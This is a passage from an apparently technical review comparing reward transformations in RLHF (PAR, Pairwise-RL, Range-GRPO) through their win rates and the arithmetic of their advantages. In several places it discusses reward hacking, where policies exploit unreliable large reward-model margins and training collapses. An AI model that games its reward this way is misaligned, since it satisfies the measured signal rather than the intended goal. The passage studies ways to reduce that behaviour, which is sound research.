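The researchers then compared PAR with the original reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four language models. With PPO, the original reward led to a falling win rate for Gemma2-2B and a complete collapse for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. PAR avoided all three failures. With Qwen3-4B, neither reward caused a collapse, and PAR brought no clear benefit. Two of the researchers also judged 200 answer pairs from the PAR runs with Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained policy's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the language model judge's 68.5%.

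PAR made less difference with GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with the original reward fell from about 68% to 52%, and PAR finished at about 62%. For Qwen3-4B, the original reward did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO having no value network, because they think large rewards destabilise such networks. In support, they prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the returns a value network has to predict, but the limit is very loose, at one million with the discount factor in their experiments.

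Another explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of what PAR does to large margins. Suppose a group has three answers with margins of 5, 6 and 7 over the reference. Their PAR rewards are all between 0.993 and 0.999, so the differences would hardly matter under PPO. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, which are about as large as the −1.22, 0 and 1.22 it would calculate from the original rewards. PAR then only modestly changes the spacing between answers. The GRPO results are therefore the closest to a test of spacing separately from scale, and they are mixed.

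Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so a developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### Win probabilities from a pairwise judge

PAR calculates a win probability from two separate rewards. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, get the probability directly from a language model that reads both answers. In their method, Pairwise-RL, the model estimates the probability that the policy's answer is better than a fixed reference answer, then does so again with the two answers swapped. The reward is the average of the two probabilities. Averaging cancels the model's bias toward either position, so an answer identical to the reference always gets 0.5.

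Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting less reward hacking. Once the policy clearly beats the reference on a prompt, its win probability is close to 1 and further improvement barely raises the reward, so training concentrates on prompts where the two answers score similarly. But the win probability also changes little near 0, so the training signal is weak on prompts where the policy loses badly and has the most to gain.

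The method also creates a problem for PPO's value network, because the reward depends on a reference answer that the policy is not given while it writes. A value network without the reference has trouble predicting the reward, while one with it estimates values using information the policy doesn't have. The team tried both. For the version without the reference, they trained an ordinary reward model to match the judge's probabilities and used that model's rewards to train the value network.

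The team report that Pairwise-RL outperformed ordinary RLHF on internal and public tests. This is weaker evidence about margins than the LSC experiment because the pairwise judge replaces the reward model and can order the answers differently. The team also chose a KL penalty that let the policy move relatively far from its starting point. Using the same penalty weight for both methods would not make their KL divergences equal, because probabilities and Bradley-Terry rewards are on different scales.

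### Intervals instead of single rewards

PAR and LSC treat two answers with the same reward identically, even if one of the rewards is much less reliable. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, replace each reward with an interval. Their rewards come from features of an answer, such as a language model's judgements of it, rather than from a Bradley-Terry model. They set the interval's width from the scoring method's errors on labelled examples, aiming for the interval to contain the true reward 90% of the time.

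With a group of G answers, the advantage of answer i is

(1/G) × sum over the other answers j of w_ij × (c_i − c_j), where w_ij = λ / (h_i + h_j + λ).

Here c is the midpoint of an answer's interval and h is half its width. The constant λ controls how much a wide interval weakens a comparison. If all intervals have zero width, every weight is 1 and the result is the Dr. GRPO advantage, which is the reward minus the group average.

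In the paper's example, three answers have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first has a much wider interval than the others. Dr. GRPO gives the second answer an advantage of −0.007 because its midpoint is just below the average of 0.537. Range-GRPO gives the second answer +0.002 because its loss to the first is uncertain and gets less weight than its win over the third. The policy would therefore produce the second answer slightly more often instead of slightly less.

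Range-GRPO can also reverse the order of two answers. Suppose the midpoints are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20, the first interval has a half-width of 0.2, the other two have zero width, and λ is 1. The advantages of the first two answers are then 0.17 and 0.19, so the answer with the lower midpoint is reinforced more strongly. The method therefore does not isolate the effect of magnitude, but it shows how an estimate of reliability could improve on a single reward score.

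Lee and colleagues compared Range-GRPO with Dr. GRPO only on a small artificial task, in which GPT-2 had to choose the top-ranked of ten words. Dr. GRPO, which used the midpoints as rewards, averaged 31.8% accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. Range-GRPO averaged 39.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. With so few runs and so much variation, the difference could easily be due to chance. The team chose the learning rate and KL penalty separately for each method, and both ended up with no penalty, so the two policies could move different distances from their starting point.

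They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and general questions. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on mathematics tests and 56.6% on general tests, compared with 40.6% and 52.9% for TraPO, a method that selects which unlabelled questions to train on. It also beat UARM, which reduces an answer's advantage when that answer's interval is wide but can't change the advantage's sign. They ran each method only once and did not compare these results with Dr. GRPO.

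### Unreliable margins or the wrong shape

The gains from flattening large margins could mean that reward models get those margins wrong. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted win probabilities followed the judged win rates only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of 1.4. Above that, higher predictions no longer meant correspondingly better answers. Training on the original rewards still pushes the policy toward larger margins in this unreliable range, while PAR gives almost no extra reward for them. If this explanation is right, a reward model with accurate large margins wouldn't need the transformation.

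The derivation by Wang and colleagues assumes that the Bradley-Terry margins are exactly right, so it supports a different explanation, that equal steps in the margin may not be equally valuable. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference adds 2.3 to the margin, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. A developer who mainly wants answers that beat the reference would care far more about the second improvement, so even perfect margins don't reflect how much each improvement is worth to that developer.

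These studies evaluate policies in a way that favours rescaling. PAR's average reward is the predicted win rate against answers from the starting policy, and Fu and colleagues evaluate their policies mainly by the same kind of win rate. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1 point higher than the starting policy's, while another's score 6 points higher half the time and 1 point lower the other half. The first policy has a predicted win rate of 73% and an average margin of 1, and the second has a predicted win rate of 63% and an average margin of 2.5. Training on the original rewards therefore favours the second policy, while PAR favours the first, even if the reward model makes no mistakes.

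The LSC results suggest that shape matters to some extent, since the improvement appeared even at low KL divergences, where reward hacking is usually rare. Experiments with an exact gold reward would separate the two explanations more clearly. At a given KL divergence, no transformation of an exact gold reward can raise the optimal policy's average gold reward, so if a transformation of a learned reward raises it, the learned margins must have been faulty. If a transformation of the exact gold reward raises the win rate, the improvement must come from the shape. Wang et al. and Fu et al. trained policies on learned rewards and graded them mainly by win rates, so their results mix the two effects.
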